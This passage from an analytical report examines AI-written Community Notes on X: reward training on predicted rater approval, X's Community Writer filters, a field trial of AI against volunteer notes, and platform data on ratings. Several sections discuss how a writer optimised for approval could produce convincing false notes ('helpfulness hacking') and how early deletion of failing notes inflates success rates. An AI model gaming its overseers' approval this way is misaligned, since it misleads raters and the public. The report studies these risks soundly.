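Choosing among finished drafts is a fairly weak use of ratings, because the result can be no better than the best draft. Li and colleagues proposed training the writing model itself, with a method they called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). They adapted it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. In that method, a small group of people compares pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is adjusted to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

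In RLCF, the reward model would learn to predict the ratings that many different types of Community Notes rater would give a note. For each new draft, the system would use the predicted ratings of a varied panel to calculate the expected helpfulness score, i_n, which would be the reward. In the worked example of the bridging formula, a note that a one-sided panel strongly liked scored 0.33, while one that a balanced panel liked scored 0.70. A model trained on this reward would gradually stop writing notes of the first kind and write more of the second.

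Neither the reward nor the score it predicts depends directly on whether the note is true. Accuracy improves only where raters tend to notice errors and the reward model has learned that they do.

Li and colleagues suggest giving extra reward to drafts with an unusual style or approach, to stop the model settling on safe, bland notes. This could keep the notes varied, but it would not reduce the reward for a convincing false note. Their suggestion that models learn to verify sources automatically as they write comes closer to addressing that problem.

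X discloses less about how it trained CN Grok. Miller and colleagues report "specialized post-training", meaning further training of an existing model, to improve its research, judgement and presentation. They say this training uses information about what people found helpful in the past, so that the model will write notes people find helpful. They do not call this RLCF or publish a reward function. Three of them also worked on the RLCF proposal, so the idea may well have influenced the model.

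The description would also fit a simpler method, in which the model learns to imitate notes that have already gained Helpful status. The difference matters for oversight because a model that imitates approved notes will tend to copy their strengths and mistakes, while one rewarded for predicted approval can find new ways to win it, including some that no human writer has tried.

Raters can also change a note without any training, as they do in Collaborative Notes by criticizing drafts. According to X's description in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, the system itself decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement.

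### When predicted approval decides what raters see

The Community Writer uses forecasts of raters' approval at almost every stage. They help it decide which posts to consider, which of three drafts to prefer, and which notes to submit or delete. CN Grok has also learned from raters' past decisions. The writers also look for evidence, and the Screenshot Rejector tests one kind of evidence strictly. The Helpfulness Rejector can open sources too, but X trained it to predict what raters will think of the note.

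The result may be fewer false notes, but ones that are harder to recognise. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are false, and that 80 of those have flaws raters would notice while 20 look as sound as the true ones. If a filter that predicts approval passes half of the drafts that look sound and a tenth of those that don't, raters will receive 450 true notes, 8 visibly flawed ones and 10 convincing false ones.

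In this invented case, the filter cuts the share of false notes from 10% to about 4%, but convincing falsehoods now make up more than half of the errors, up from a fifth. By the time raters make the final check, the filter has removed most of the errors they are good at catching, so their approval adds less protection than it would on unfiltered drafts.

When a rejector blocks an accurate note because one camp would dislike it, raters never see it and the public record has no votes on it. X could measure how often this happens by sending raters a small random sample of rejected drafts and having someone separately check their accuracy. The random trial of Grok 4.20 notes does not measure this, because those notes had already passed the same rejectors.

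None of this requires a model that intends to deceive. Miller and colleagues wanted to respect the community's preferences and save volunteers' time, and each component is a sensible way to do that. Together, the components optimise the system for its supervisors' approval, which is one of the conditions for an informative test of oversight.

### Who runs the writers

The first AI note that raters approved came from an independent project. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the project's pipeline, which is much simpler than X's. Perplexity, an AI search service, researched the post, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a note. Claude then read the linked page to check whether it supported the note, and final filters removed notes that answered sarcasm or made only a trivial correction. The investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation funded the project.

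Young called the early writer "mediocre" and said it tended to claim that something had not happened based on only a few search results. It was therefore instructed to report what a source positively established. For example, when rumours spread that Donald Trump had died, it was supposed to write that he had been seen golfing on a certain date and let readers conclude that he was alive.

Other outsiders have built AI note writers for particular subjects. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publishes every step taken by a bot that covers US politicians, federal policy and election integrity. Mahadevan expects the bot to get a low helpfulness rating, and X's quota would then limit how many notes it could write, even if they were accurate.

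Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, runs an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and approves each note herself before it goes to raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official has already published. Officials also post explanations on X, but the bot can read those only if she pays for access.

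DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with Alexios Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman, reported that X operates the six accounts that now write more than 90% of all AI notes. They wrote the piece after X had published the Community Writer's code. As late as May 2026, Indicator had wrongly attributed the dominant AI accounts to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". DiResta argues that a programme designed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company has returned much of that power to it.

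X says its AI note writer gets no special treatment. According to Miller and colleagues, it runs separately from the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface for writing notes, and faces the same entry checks, quota and scoring algorithm as all other writers.

DiResta's objection is mainly about resources, so both accounts can be true. X can run its own models and search its own posts without paying what outsiders pay. In June its accounts generated about 240,000 draft notes to get roughly 3,600 Helpful ones, and few volunteers could afford to generate that many. An outside developer who trained a rival to CN Grok might also violate X's ban on using its content to fine-tune foundation models.

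X runs the system that writes most AI-written notes, and it also designed the supervision of that system. It sets the feed thresholds and the slope of the quota, decides how ClaimOpinion is trained, and maintains the algorithm that turns ratings into a verdict. Raters can still reject any note, and volunteers can write about any post.

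## A field trial of AI and human notes on the same posts

From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, ran their own AI note writer on X and compared its notes with those volunteers wrote about the same posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes this as the first field evaluation of AI fact-checking on a live platform. Both researchers had helped write the 2025 proposal to let AI into Community Notes, but they used X's public interface and published their code and prompts.

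Their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings. Each AI note carried X's purple label.

The system was much simpler than X's Community Writer. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, drafted one. The draft had to pass checks on its links and length, and X's ClaimOpinion model scored its quality. GPT-5-mini's prompt included instructions to write notes that people with different viewpoints would approve, and not to invent facts.

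The trial did not assign posts at random. The AI wrote notes on posts from X's feed when it found enough evidence, and volunteers chose which posts to write about. As a result, 783 of the posts have only an AI note, and just 814 have both AI and human notes.

### Why the raw result favours people

On the platform's own measure of success, the volunteers did better:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
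| Reached Helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Received Not Helpful status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Median time to Helpful status | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

But the AI started late, because it had to wait for posts to reach X's feed. On the posts with both kinds of note, volunteers had written 66% of their notes before the AI's appeared. An early note is visible for longer and sits higher on the page, so it collects more ratings, which helps its score because the formula holds back notes with few ratings. About 30% of the AI notes never got the ten ratings that Helpful status requires in practice, compared with 14% of the human notes.

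Excluding notes with fewer than ten ratings narrows the gap from five percentage points to about two (18.7% against 20.9%). Among notes with at least thirty ratings, the two percentages are nearly equal (27.9% against 27.0%).

This filter is flawed because it partly selects notes that have already succeeded. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) estimates that the number of ratings jumps by 39.3% when X starts displaying a note. The filter also keeps 64% of the human notes but only 42% of the AI notes, so it may leave an unusually strong set of AI notes. When Li and Bakker applied the thirty-rating minimum only to posts with both kinds of note, the human notes were slightly ahead again, at 27.0% against 23.9%, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

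A better check is to compare notes written at nearly the same time. Li and Bakker found 190 AI notes for which at least one human note was written on the same post within an hour before or after. In this group, the AI notes had a median of 54 ratings and 21.6% reached Helpful status, compared with 57 ratings and 22.8% for the human notes. So timing probably explains most of the difference in exposure, and therefore most of the raw gap in how often notes reached Helpful status. However, the group covers only 12% of the AI notes, and posts that attract two notes within an hour are probably unusually prominent.

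Starting later may also have helped the AI. By then, news organisations had had longer to report on the claim, and users had replied to the post. The AI's research prompt included an instruction to read the top comments for possible lines of fact-checking. Comparing notes from the same hour mostly removes this advantage, which remains when both notes are given the same number of ratings. In the same-hour comparison, the AI notes averaged a score of 0.28, against 0.25 for the volunteers' notes, a difference just short of statistical significance. With windows of 30 and 90 minutes, the AI's lead in score was significant, but its success rate was still about the same as the volunteers'.

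Across Community Notes as a whole, late notes do worse. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.51 between the delay in writing notes and the share that reach Helpful status. Part of the reason may be that harder posts take longer to check. Lateness is now much less of a problem for X's own AI writer. According to Miller and colleagues, in June 2026 it wrote the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one.

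### Ratings from left, centre and right

Li and Bakker's main analysis sets note statuses aside and looks at individual ratings. They counted raters with a rater factor below −0.15 as left-leaning and those above 0.15 as right-leaning, and calculated the average share of ratings per note that were "helpful" or "not helpful":

| Raters | Helpful: AI | Helpful: human | Not helpful: AI | Not helpful: human |
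|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

These averages do not allow for the fact that some raters are generous and some notes attract unusual panels. Li and Bakker therefore fitted a model that predicts each rating, on the algorithm's scale from 0 to 1, and allows for differences between individual raters and notes. If f is the rater factor, the estimated advantage of an AI note is

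AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087·f − 0.190·f²

For a rater exactly in the centre, f is zero and the advantage is 0.104, or about ten points on a hundred-point scale. The squared term reduces it towards both extremes, and the middle term makes it fall faster on the right:

| Rater factor | Estimated AI advantage |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 5 points |
| −0.5 | 10 points |
| 0 | 10 points |
| +0.5 | 1 point |
| +0.8 | −9 points |

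By this formula, raters beyond about +0.55 prefer human notes. The exact crossing point depends on the choice of a smooth curve, so it deserves little weight. But in a version of the model with three groups instead of the curve, the AI's advantage among right-leaning raters is also only about one point, probably too small to tell from zero. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get more positive ratings across the political spectrum. The evidence for this is strong for left-leaning and neutral raters, but for right-leaning raters it rests mainly on the simple averages.

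The difference between raters on the left and right affects which notes X displays. Under the bridging algorithm, a note's score rises less if its ratings are ten points higher on the left and in the centre but only one point higher on the right than if they are ten points higher in all three groups. This may partly explain why a ten-point advantage in ratings coincides with almost equal average scores on the platform.

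The size of the advantage also varies with the method. It is 9.6 points when the analysis includes only posts with both kinds of note. It falls to 6.6 points if the statistical model accounts for differences between posts instead of differences between notes. Adjusting for the time between a note's creation and each rating hardly changes the advantage.

### Raters who judged every note on a post

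For their second correction, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, so each note on that post had the same raters, however late it arrived. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts, and they reran the bridging algorithm on only those ratings.

The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the AI notes' estimated advantage was 0.019, small but statistically significant. In the recalculation, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes reached Helpful status, while 0.90% of AI notes and 1.39% of human notes received Not Helpful status. Neither difference was significant. The low rates of Helpful status are unsurprising because the notes had only about eight ratings each.

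These raters resembled the wider pool in leniency and political leaning, and the posts covered a similar mix of topics. People who rate every note on a post may still be unusual in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

Li and Bakker also controlled for differences between raters by looking at 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these cases, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest, so about 16% of all the comparisons favoured the AI note and 13% favoured the human one.

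If wins and losses were equally large on average, the AI's advantage among these raters would be under three points, much less than ten. The many ties suggest that raters often judge something the two notes share. For example, someone who thinks a post is a joke may reject both notes, and someone who thinks it is plainly false may welcome both. Much of the ten-point advantage may therefore come from differences in who rated which notes, and on which posts.

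A final comparison uses X's own scores for AI and human notes on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs. But posts with several human notes contribute several pairs each, and when every post counts equally, the AI's share falls to 46.4%. This is probably because the AI did well against the weaker notes on posts with several human notes, and less well on posts with only one. These scores still reflect the AI's timing disadvantage, so they probably understate how well raters would receive its notes on equal terms.

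Together, the checks suggest that with equal exposure, raters liked this writer's notes at least as much as the volunteers' notes, and probably slightly more. The trial gives little reason to think that a larger share of the writer's notes would have been displayed.

### Where the advantage was largest

Li and Bakker fitted the rating model again for each topic. The figures are the AI's advantage among centrist raters, in points, with standard errors in brackets:

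| Topic | All posts | Posts with both kinds of note |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 17.0 (5.0) | 11.7 (7.1) |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 14.5 (4.2) | 15.9 (5.5) |
| Social and cultural issues | 13.8 (2.3) | 13.7 (2.7) |
| Economy and finance | 13.5 (4.1) | 11.4 (5.1) |
| Politics and elections | 11.3 (1.9) | 9.5 (2.3) |
| Sports | 9.4 (3.8) | 10.9 (4.4) |
| Geopolitics and conflicts | 7.4 (2.2) | 7.4 (2.7) |
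| Celebrity and viral content | 7.0 (2.0) | 5.9 (2.5) |
| Science and technology | 6.5 (4.1) | 4.0 (5.2) |
| AI-generated content | 3.1 (3.8) | 1.6 (5.7) |
| Other | 0.5 (3.9) | 0.1 (4.6) |

The standard errors leave the order uncertain. Health ranks first across all posts, but the data don't clearly separate it from politics. The difference between health and AI-generated content is more certain. Li and Bakker's explanation is that many authoritative sources contradict health claims and conspiracy theories, while their AI writer had no special tools for detecting synthetic images. The writer also saw only thumbnails of videos, and its advantage was smaller on posts with video (8.6 points) than on text-only posts (12.7).

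This pattern is mildly encouraging for human oversight, because the AI's lead was smallest where it was least able to check the facts. GPT-5-mini writes smoothly on any subject, so if raters responded only to polish, it should have done about equally well everywhere. But volunteers may be better at spotting fake images, which would produce the same pattern even if raters never looked at the evidence.

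### The reasons raters gave

Raters in the trial used tags to explain their ratings. They tagged AI notes more often than human notes for neutral language and good sources, and when they rejected an AI note, they were more likely to say that the post needed no note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, found the same pattern in 1.7 million ratings of notes by all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. Among "helpful" ratings, the tag "cites good sources" was 5.6 percentage points more common for AI notes than for human notes, and "addresses the claim directly" was 6.4 points more common. Among "not helpful" ratings, complaints about argumentative or biased language were 12.1 points less common for AI notes, and complaints about opinion or speculation were 10.8 points less common. Raters chose "note not needed" in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of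 AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes.

The trial's AI notes were longer than the human notes, averaging 36 words against 27, and included more links, averaging 1.5 against 1.2. They cited Reuters more often (in 7.7% of notes, against 1.6% for the volunteers' notes) and posts on X less often (4.2% against 18.7%).

When Li and Bakker controlled for length, number of links, reading level, emotional tone and toxicity, the AI's advantage fell only from 10.4 to 8.8 points. Human notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but the number of links made almost no difference for AI notes. Human notes that linked to X also tended to get better ratings, perhaps because those links often led to the original clip or statement. Simple measures of style and sourcing therefore explain little of the AI notes' advantage. Raters may have preferred the AI notes for their accuracy or relevance,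 or for a kind of fluency that these measures miss.

A good note should have neutral wording and visible sources, but an AI engaged in helpfulness hacking would imitate these features too. A rater can also tick "cites good sources" without opening the source, and the tick doesn't show whether they did.

### What the label may have done

Raters could see which notes came from an AI, so their marks combine a judgement of the text with any attitude towards its author. Experiments on other kinds of text disagree about how much this matters:

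- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that adults in a representative UK sample judged an article less accurate when it carried an AI label.
- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read policy messages. The label had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the messages were.
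- In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave online comments an average trust rating of 3.69 when the label named a human author and 2.88 when it named an AI. Comments with no label scored 2.71, about the same as the AI-labelled ones.

Human notes on X have no label, but contributors know that unlabelled notes come from people, so either comparison in the third experiment could be the relevant one. The label on AI notes probably either lowered their approval somewhat or had no effect. If it lowered approval, the trial slightly understates how much raters liked the text itself.

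Dislike of AI might also change who rates. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* finds that across the platform, AI notes have a median of 12 raters and human notes 23, and that 4.8% of the suggestions on Collaborative Notes object to the use of AI. If hostile raters ignored AI notes instead of voting them down, the remaining ratings would be too favourable. Among notes written within an hour of each other, the AI notes drew almost as many ratings as the human ones, which is some evidence against this. X could settle this by hiding the AI label from a random group of raters.

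The effect of reading order is harder to assess. Many raters probably read a human note before the AI's. The AI note may then have looked redundant, or the human note may have convinced them that the post was false and made them more willing to approve another correction. Using the same raters for every note does not remove either effect, but randomising the order would.

### One writer and the posts it chose

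The AI could decline to write a note on any post. When it decided that no note was needed, volunteers still wrote one on 39% of the posts, and 7.8% of the posts got a human note with Helpful status. When it found too little evidence, volunteers wrote notes on 45% of the posts, and 12.2% got a Helpful one. Volunteers wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts it had skipped for lack of evidence, and on 73% of the posts about AI-generated content. The comparison excludes those human notes, so it covers the posts where the AI was most confident of its evidence and leaves out many where people knew more or had better tools.

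The posts were also unusual for X. Between 5.0% and 5.4% of them concerned conspiracies or pseudoscience, compared with 1.1% of a sample of English-language posts that had only human notes. Video was also more common. Human notes in the trial reached Helpful status about twice as often as human notes across the platform, which do so 8.9% of the time according to the R Street Institute. Li and Bakker calculate that their AI writer's hit rate beat that of 85% of human note writers, but most of those people wrote about posts where success is rarer. The human notes' 18.02% rate on the same posts is a fairer comparison.

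All the AI notes came from one system, built from two models that newer ones have since surpassed. The results may not apply to AI writers trained on raters' past decisions, such as CN Grok, or to developers who try to get raters to approve false notes.

### Approval without a check on accuracy

The trial measures raters' approval of the notes, and nobody independently checked whether the notes were true. Li and Bakker treat the ratings as ground truth for users' judgement, which is different from whether a note is true. The data also don't show how long raters spent on a note or whether they followed its links.

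The difference between the average scores of 0.21 and 0.18 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The AI may have researched the posts more thoroughly, and raters may have noticed. Or the AI may have made as many mistakes as the volunteers, or more, but written notes that raters found more convincing. Human oversight would be working only in the first case.

Fact-checkers could tell the two apart by reviewing the notes without knowing who wrote them. In this trial, 211 AI notes and 240 human notes reached Helpful status, few enough for a small team to check them all. The fact-checkers would also need to review a sample of the notes that raters rejected or left without a verdict, to estimate how many accurate notes the raters kept from the public.

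## Platform records on volume, success and rating capacity

AI writers have moved the main bottleneck in Community Notes from writing notes to evaluating them, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026). People still have to decide whether each note fits its post and tells readers something useful.

Researchers can use X's public files to examine this across all writers and posts, whereas the field trial followed a single AI writer. But writers choose their posts and raters choose their notes, so a difference in success between AI and human notes may come from those choices rather than from the notes themselves.

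### The growth of AI writing

AI accounts went from almost nothing to more than half of all displayed notes within a year:

| Period | AI share of notes written | AI share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% (93 notes) | |
| December 2025 | 5.6% (3,688 notes) | about 11% |
| January 2026 | 9.9% (7,641 notes) | about 18% (early January) |
| 1–23 March 2026 | 12.7% (7,901 notes) | |
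| First three weeks of May 2026 | | 50.3% (eight accounts) |
| 2–29 June 2026 | 41% (Community Writer only) | 52% (Community Writer only) |
| September 2026 | | 55% (X's six accounts only) |

The R Street Institute counted the notes written up to March. The shares of displayed notes for December and January come from Indicator, and the May share comes from a later Indicator article. The June figures are from Miller and colleagues, and the September figure is from DiResta. The rows from May onwards leave out some AI accounts, so the full AI share was probably a little higher.

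Most of the growth came after March. In the first 23 days of that month, all AI writers combined produced about 340 notes a day. In June, the Community Writer alone made about 40,000 submissions in four weeks, or 1,430 a day. Studies that end in March therefore cover a period when AI was still a minor contributor to the programme.

### Why the success rates differ from the field trial

The R Street Institute's study covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to 23 March 2026:

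| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Not Helpful status | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needs More Ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Helpful share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Average ratings per note | 54.8 | 81.3 |
| Ratings per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often as human notes. In the field trial, however, Li and Bakker found that 13.07% of their AI writer's notes reached it, compared with 18.02% of volunteers' notes.

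The choice of posts explains much of the contradiction, since even volunteers did about twice as well on the trial's posts as they do across the platform. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already questioned, while volunteers also write about posts that hardly anyone has seen. AI writers therefore have an advantage in the platform-wide comparison because they work on more promising posts.

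The two studies also cover different writers. Li and Bakker tested one system, while the R Street Institute pooled 24 AI accounts, of which the seven largest wrote 74% of the notes. X's quota lets successful AI writers post more notes and limits the others, so the pooled rate gives successful writers more weight. One account succeeded on 31.6% of its notes with a verdict, but it wrote only 101 notes, so it barely affects the pooled rate.

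In 17.6% of human notes, the writer argued that the post was *not* misleading. AI cannot submit such notes, and X does not show them to the public. Removing them would raise the human success rate to 10.9% at most, so they explain only a little of the gap. Some notes counted as human may also have been automated. Fortune (2025) reported that the most prolific English-language contributor up to March 2025 was a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about crypto scams.

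The study's human figures are somewhat uncertain because its monthly counts of human notes add up to 440,130, which is 12% more than the 392,451 in the main comparison. The discrepancy is too small to overturn a twofold difference, but it makes the decimal places less meaningful.

### The trouble with counting only verdicts

The R Street Institute prefers a different measure, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a verdict. That share is 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. The measure is meant to avoid penalising good notes that nobody rated, but it excludes most notes, since only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict.

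Writers can also raise this figure by deleting failing notes early, as the Community Writer does. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 20 become Helpful, five are heading for Not Helpful status and 75 never get a verdict. If it deletes none, its success rate is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. If it deletes four of the five failing notes after a few bad ratings, the rate rises to 20 ÷ 21, or 95%, even though raters judged the notes the same way.

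Miller and colleagues avoid this problem in their June evaluation by counting a deleted note as a low-quality outcome. They compared notes that had been deleted, had a verdict, or had enough ratings to receive one. The Community Writer still had the highest Helpful rate, but its lead over other AI writers was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). About 9% of all its submissions, including deleted notes, became Helpful. According to DiResta, that rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

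The choice of measure most affects the R Street Institute's estimate of what more ratings would achieve. The institute classed 7,040 AI notes as under-reviewed and applied each writer's success rate among notes with verdicts to them. It estimated that 6,193 would become Helpful if enough people rated them, roughly doubling the number of displayed AI notes.

The estimate of 6,193 additional displayed notes is probably far too high, because many notes get no verdict even after enough attention from raters. Of the notes that raters had given enough attention, the study counted 5,673 as Helpful (26%), 718 as Not Helpful and 15,459 as blocked by the algorithm for being polarising. If the under-reviewed notes reached Helpful status at the same rate, about 1,830 more would be displayed. The field trial supports this lower figure, since 27.9% of its AI notes with at least thirty ratings reached Helpful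 status.

### Ratings per displayed note

The R Street Institute compared how efficiently AI and human notes use volunteers' time by dividing all the ratings on each group's notes by the number of notes displayed with Helpful status. AI notes received 1,724,015 ratings and 5,673 were displayed, or one for every 304 ratings. Human notes received 31,895,441 ratings and 35,118 were displayed, or one for every 908.

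A note needs only about ten ratings to reach Helpful status, so neither figure is the number of ratings required for a decision. Both totals include ratings on notes that X never displayed and ratings that arrived after a note was displayed.

AI's advantage comes mainly from a higher success rate and from fewer ratings on the average note. The study also attributes part of it to fewer ratings wasted on notes that raters rejected, but that can't explain much, because rejected notes took only 2.4% of the ratings on AI notes and 3.4% of those on human notes. Leaving them out lowers the figure from 304 to 297 for AI notes and from 908 to 877 for human notes.

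The balance between those two sources had shifted by June. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer submitted 41% of all notes, accounted for 52% of the displayed ones and used 22% of the ratings. These shares allow a direct comparison with everyone else:

| Comparison | Success rate | Ratings per note | Ratings per displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 2.0 times as high for AI | 67% as many for AI | 33% as many for AI |
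| Community Writer and all other writers, June 2026 | 1.6 times as high for the Community Writer | 41% as many for the Community Writer | 26% as many for the Community Writer |

In the earlier period, AI notes needed fewer ratings per successful note, mainly because a larger share of them succeeded. The Community Writer's savings in June came mainly from each note receiving fewer ratings. Its designers built the filters and early deletion for this purpose.

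The Community Writer's displayed notes may also have had fewer ratings each than other displayed notes. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for the top human writers. If the share was also 17% for all other writers, each displayed Community Writer note would have had less than half as many ratings as other displayed notes. The true gap is probably smaller, because ordinary writers succeed less often than top writers and more of the ratings on their notes go to notes that don't become Helpful.

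### Too few ratings or too much disagreement

About 88% of all notes currently have Needs More Ratings status, and DiResta finds that this share has changed little in three years. The backlog predates AI writers. Indicator reported in 2025 that the share of notes with Helpful status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, before X admitted any AI writer. But the number of notes without a verdict still rises as the total grows. The R Street Institute counted about 60,000 notes submitted in September 2025 and 77,500 in February 2026.

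More ratings would help some of these notes but make little difference to others. In June, the 54% with fewer than ten ratings had practically no chance of being displayed, while the other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement among raters. Of the AI notes up to March that had no verdict, the R Street Institute classed 31% as under-reviewed and 69% as blocked for polarisation, which suggests that disagreement was the bigger obstacle.

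Disagreement among raters can keep an accurate note from gaining Helpful status, as happened in a dispute about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press (AP) website as it updated the vote count, and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The AP, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers soon wrote about it. DiResta reports that people and AI writers submitted notes, but none gained Helpful status. The raters had plenty of evidence and interest in the subject, so more volunteers with the same range of views would probably not have changed the outcome.

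The polarisation category may also include notes that nobody on the other side of the political spectrum has read. According to the R Street Institute, the algorithm can block a note because its support comes from one end of the spectrum, even if no one at the other end has voted against it. Such a note looks polarising but lacks raters from the other end, and a couple of approvals from them could be enough to display it, as in the worked example of the bridging formula.

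Low rating counts are just as hard to interpret. A note may have few ratings because hardly anyone saw the post, raters were busy elsewhere, or they read the note, did not think much of it and left without rating it. Miller and colleagues mention that contributors are free to ignore notes they don't find helpful. X's files record votes, so they don't show when someone reads a note without voting.

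### Whether raters have kept up

The overall supply of ratings looks sufficient at first. The notes in the R Street Institute's study received about 33.6 million ratings in 204 days, or 165,000 a day. Based on the Community Writer's 41% share, writers submitted roughly 3,500 notes a day in June. Giving each note ten ratings would take 35,000 a day, about a fifth of the daily supply.

Many notes still get too few ratings because raters choose what to rate and concentrate on the same notes. AI notes in the study had an average of 55 ratings and human notes 81, but thousands had fewer than ten. Once X displays a note, more people see and rate it, but these ratings come after the decision to display it. The programme therefore has enough ratings in total, but few ways of directing them to the notes that need them. The R Street Institute proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good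 records. That would probably increase the number of displayed notes, but it would also give new writers and unpopular subjects an even smaller share of attention.

The pool of active raters had stopped growing before AI writers arrived. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that monthly ratings and monthly active raters had stayed roughly flat for the two years to October 2025, while enrolment kept rising. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026) counts 1.41 million people who have ever written or rated a note, up from 930,000 in December 2024. About 605,000 of them are active in a given month. At 165,000 ratings a day, each active person gives roughly eight ratings a month on average.

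The typical volunteer probably does less than that. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which analyses all public notes and ratings from 2021 to 2025, shows that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. These people are selective about what they rate and more politically polarised than contributors as a whole. When the researchers reran X's algorithm with different pools of raters, note statuses changed enough for them to call the system structurally unstable. Losing or gaining a fairly small number of heavy users could therefore change which notes the public sees, even if total ratings stayed level.

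The median AI note with a verdict got it after 6.0 hours and the median human note after 6.3, and both times fell over the seven months of the study. The R Street Institute takes this as a sign that more AI notes need not strain the system. But the medians exclude notes that never got a verdict, so they might not change even if raters were overwhelmed and ignored half of the new notes. Notes from the last weeks before the data ended also count only if their verdicts came quickly, which makes the final months look faster than they were.

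### How much effort goes into a rating

Raters could supply the same number of ratings while checking each note less carefully, and there is very little evidence on whether they do. The R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes, assuming that each rating takes 1.5 minutes. Nobody timed the raters, and neither X's public files nor the field trial's data show whether a rater opened the source.

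The best indirect evidence comes from posts that are hard to fact-check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) describes a study that scored posts by difficulty and found that difficult posts had as many notes as easy ones. But for each one-point increase in difficulty, the best-rated note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings, including 5.1 fewer "helpful" ones. The number of "not helpful" ratings fell by 1.3, which could be due to chance. Raters were also no more likely to tag notes on harder posts as incorrect, badly sourced or biased.

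The researchers conclude that people skip difficult notes rather than disagree with them. That fits the figures, although something else about difficult posts, such as a dull subject, could also put raters off. For human oversight, this failure is less dangerous than approving notes without checking them, because a note that nobody rates stays hidden. But it means raters help least with the claims that readers are least able to check themselves.

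The Community Writer probably avoids difficult claims too, because it learned which posts to choose from past posts that got a Helpful note.

The study doesn't show how the raters who stay evaluate notes. Someone who approves a note on a difficult claim may have spent half an hour checking it or may have trusted the link without checking it. This difference matters more when a note has few ratings, because each vote has more influence on the result.

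### Whether AI has displaced human writers

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human writing. Their main evidence is that the number of displayed notes per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026, counting all writers together. They also looked at which kinds of note appeared on posts with a displayed note in June:

- 42% of the posts had notes only from AI.
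- 30% had notes only from people.
- The remaining 28% had both.

They take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Without AI writers, some of those posts would probably have had no note, while volunteers might have written notes on others. The percentages cannot separate these cases because nobody knows what would have happened on the same posts without AI writers.

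The growth figure suggests that AI notes displaced some human ones. If X displayed 100 notes a day just before it admitted AI writers, all from accounts registered as human, an 86% increase would bring the total to 186. X's own six accounts wrote 55% of the displayed notes in September 2026, or about 102 of the 186. Everyone else wrote about 84, so displayed human notes fell by at least 16%, and by more if other AI writers had a noticeable share of the 84. On this estimate, the AI gain was still much larger than the human decline. The estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different weeks.

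The number of human-written notes had shown no such decline by March. The R Street Institute counted about 60,000 in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026, and concluded that AI was not displacing people. Indicator argued in May, after AI's share had jumped, that AI was displacing them. Both conclusions may have been right when they were written.

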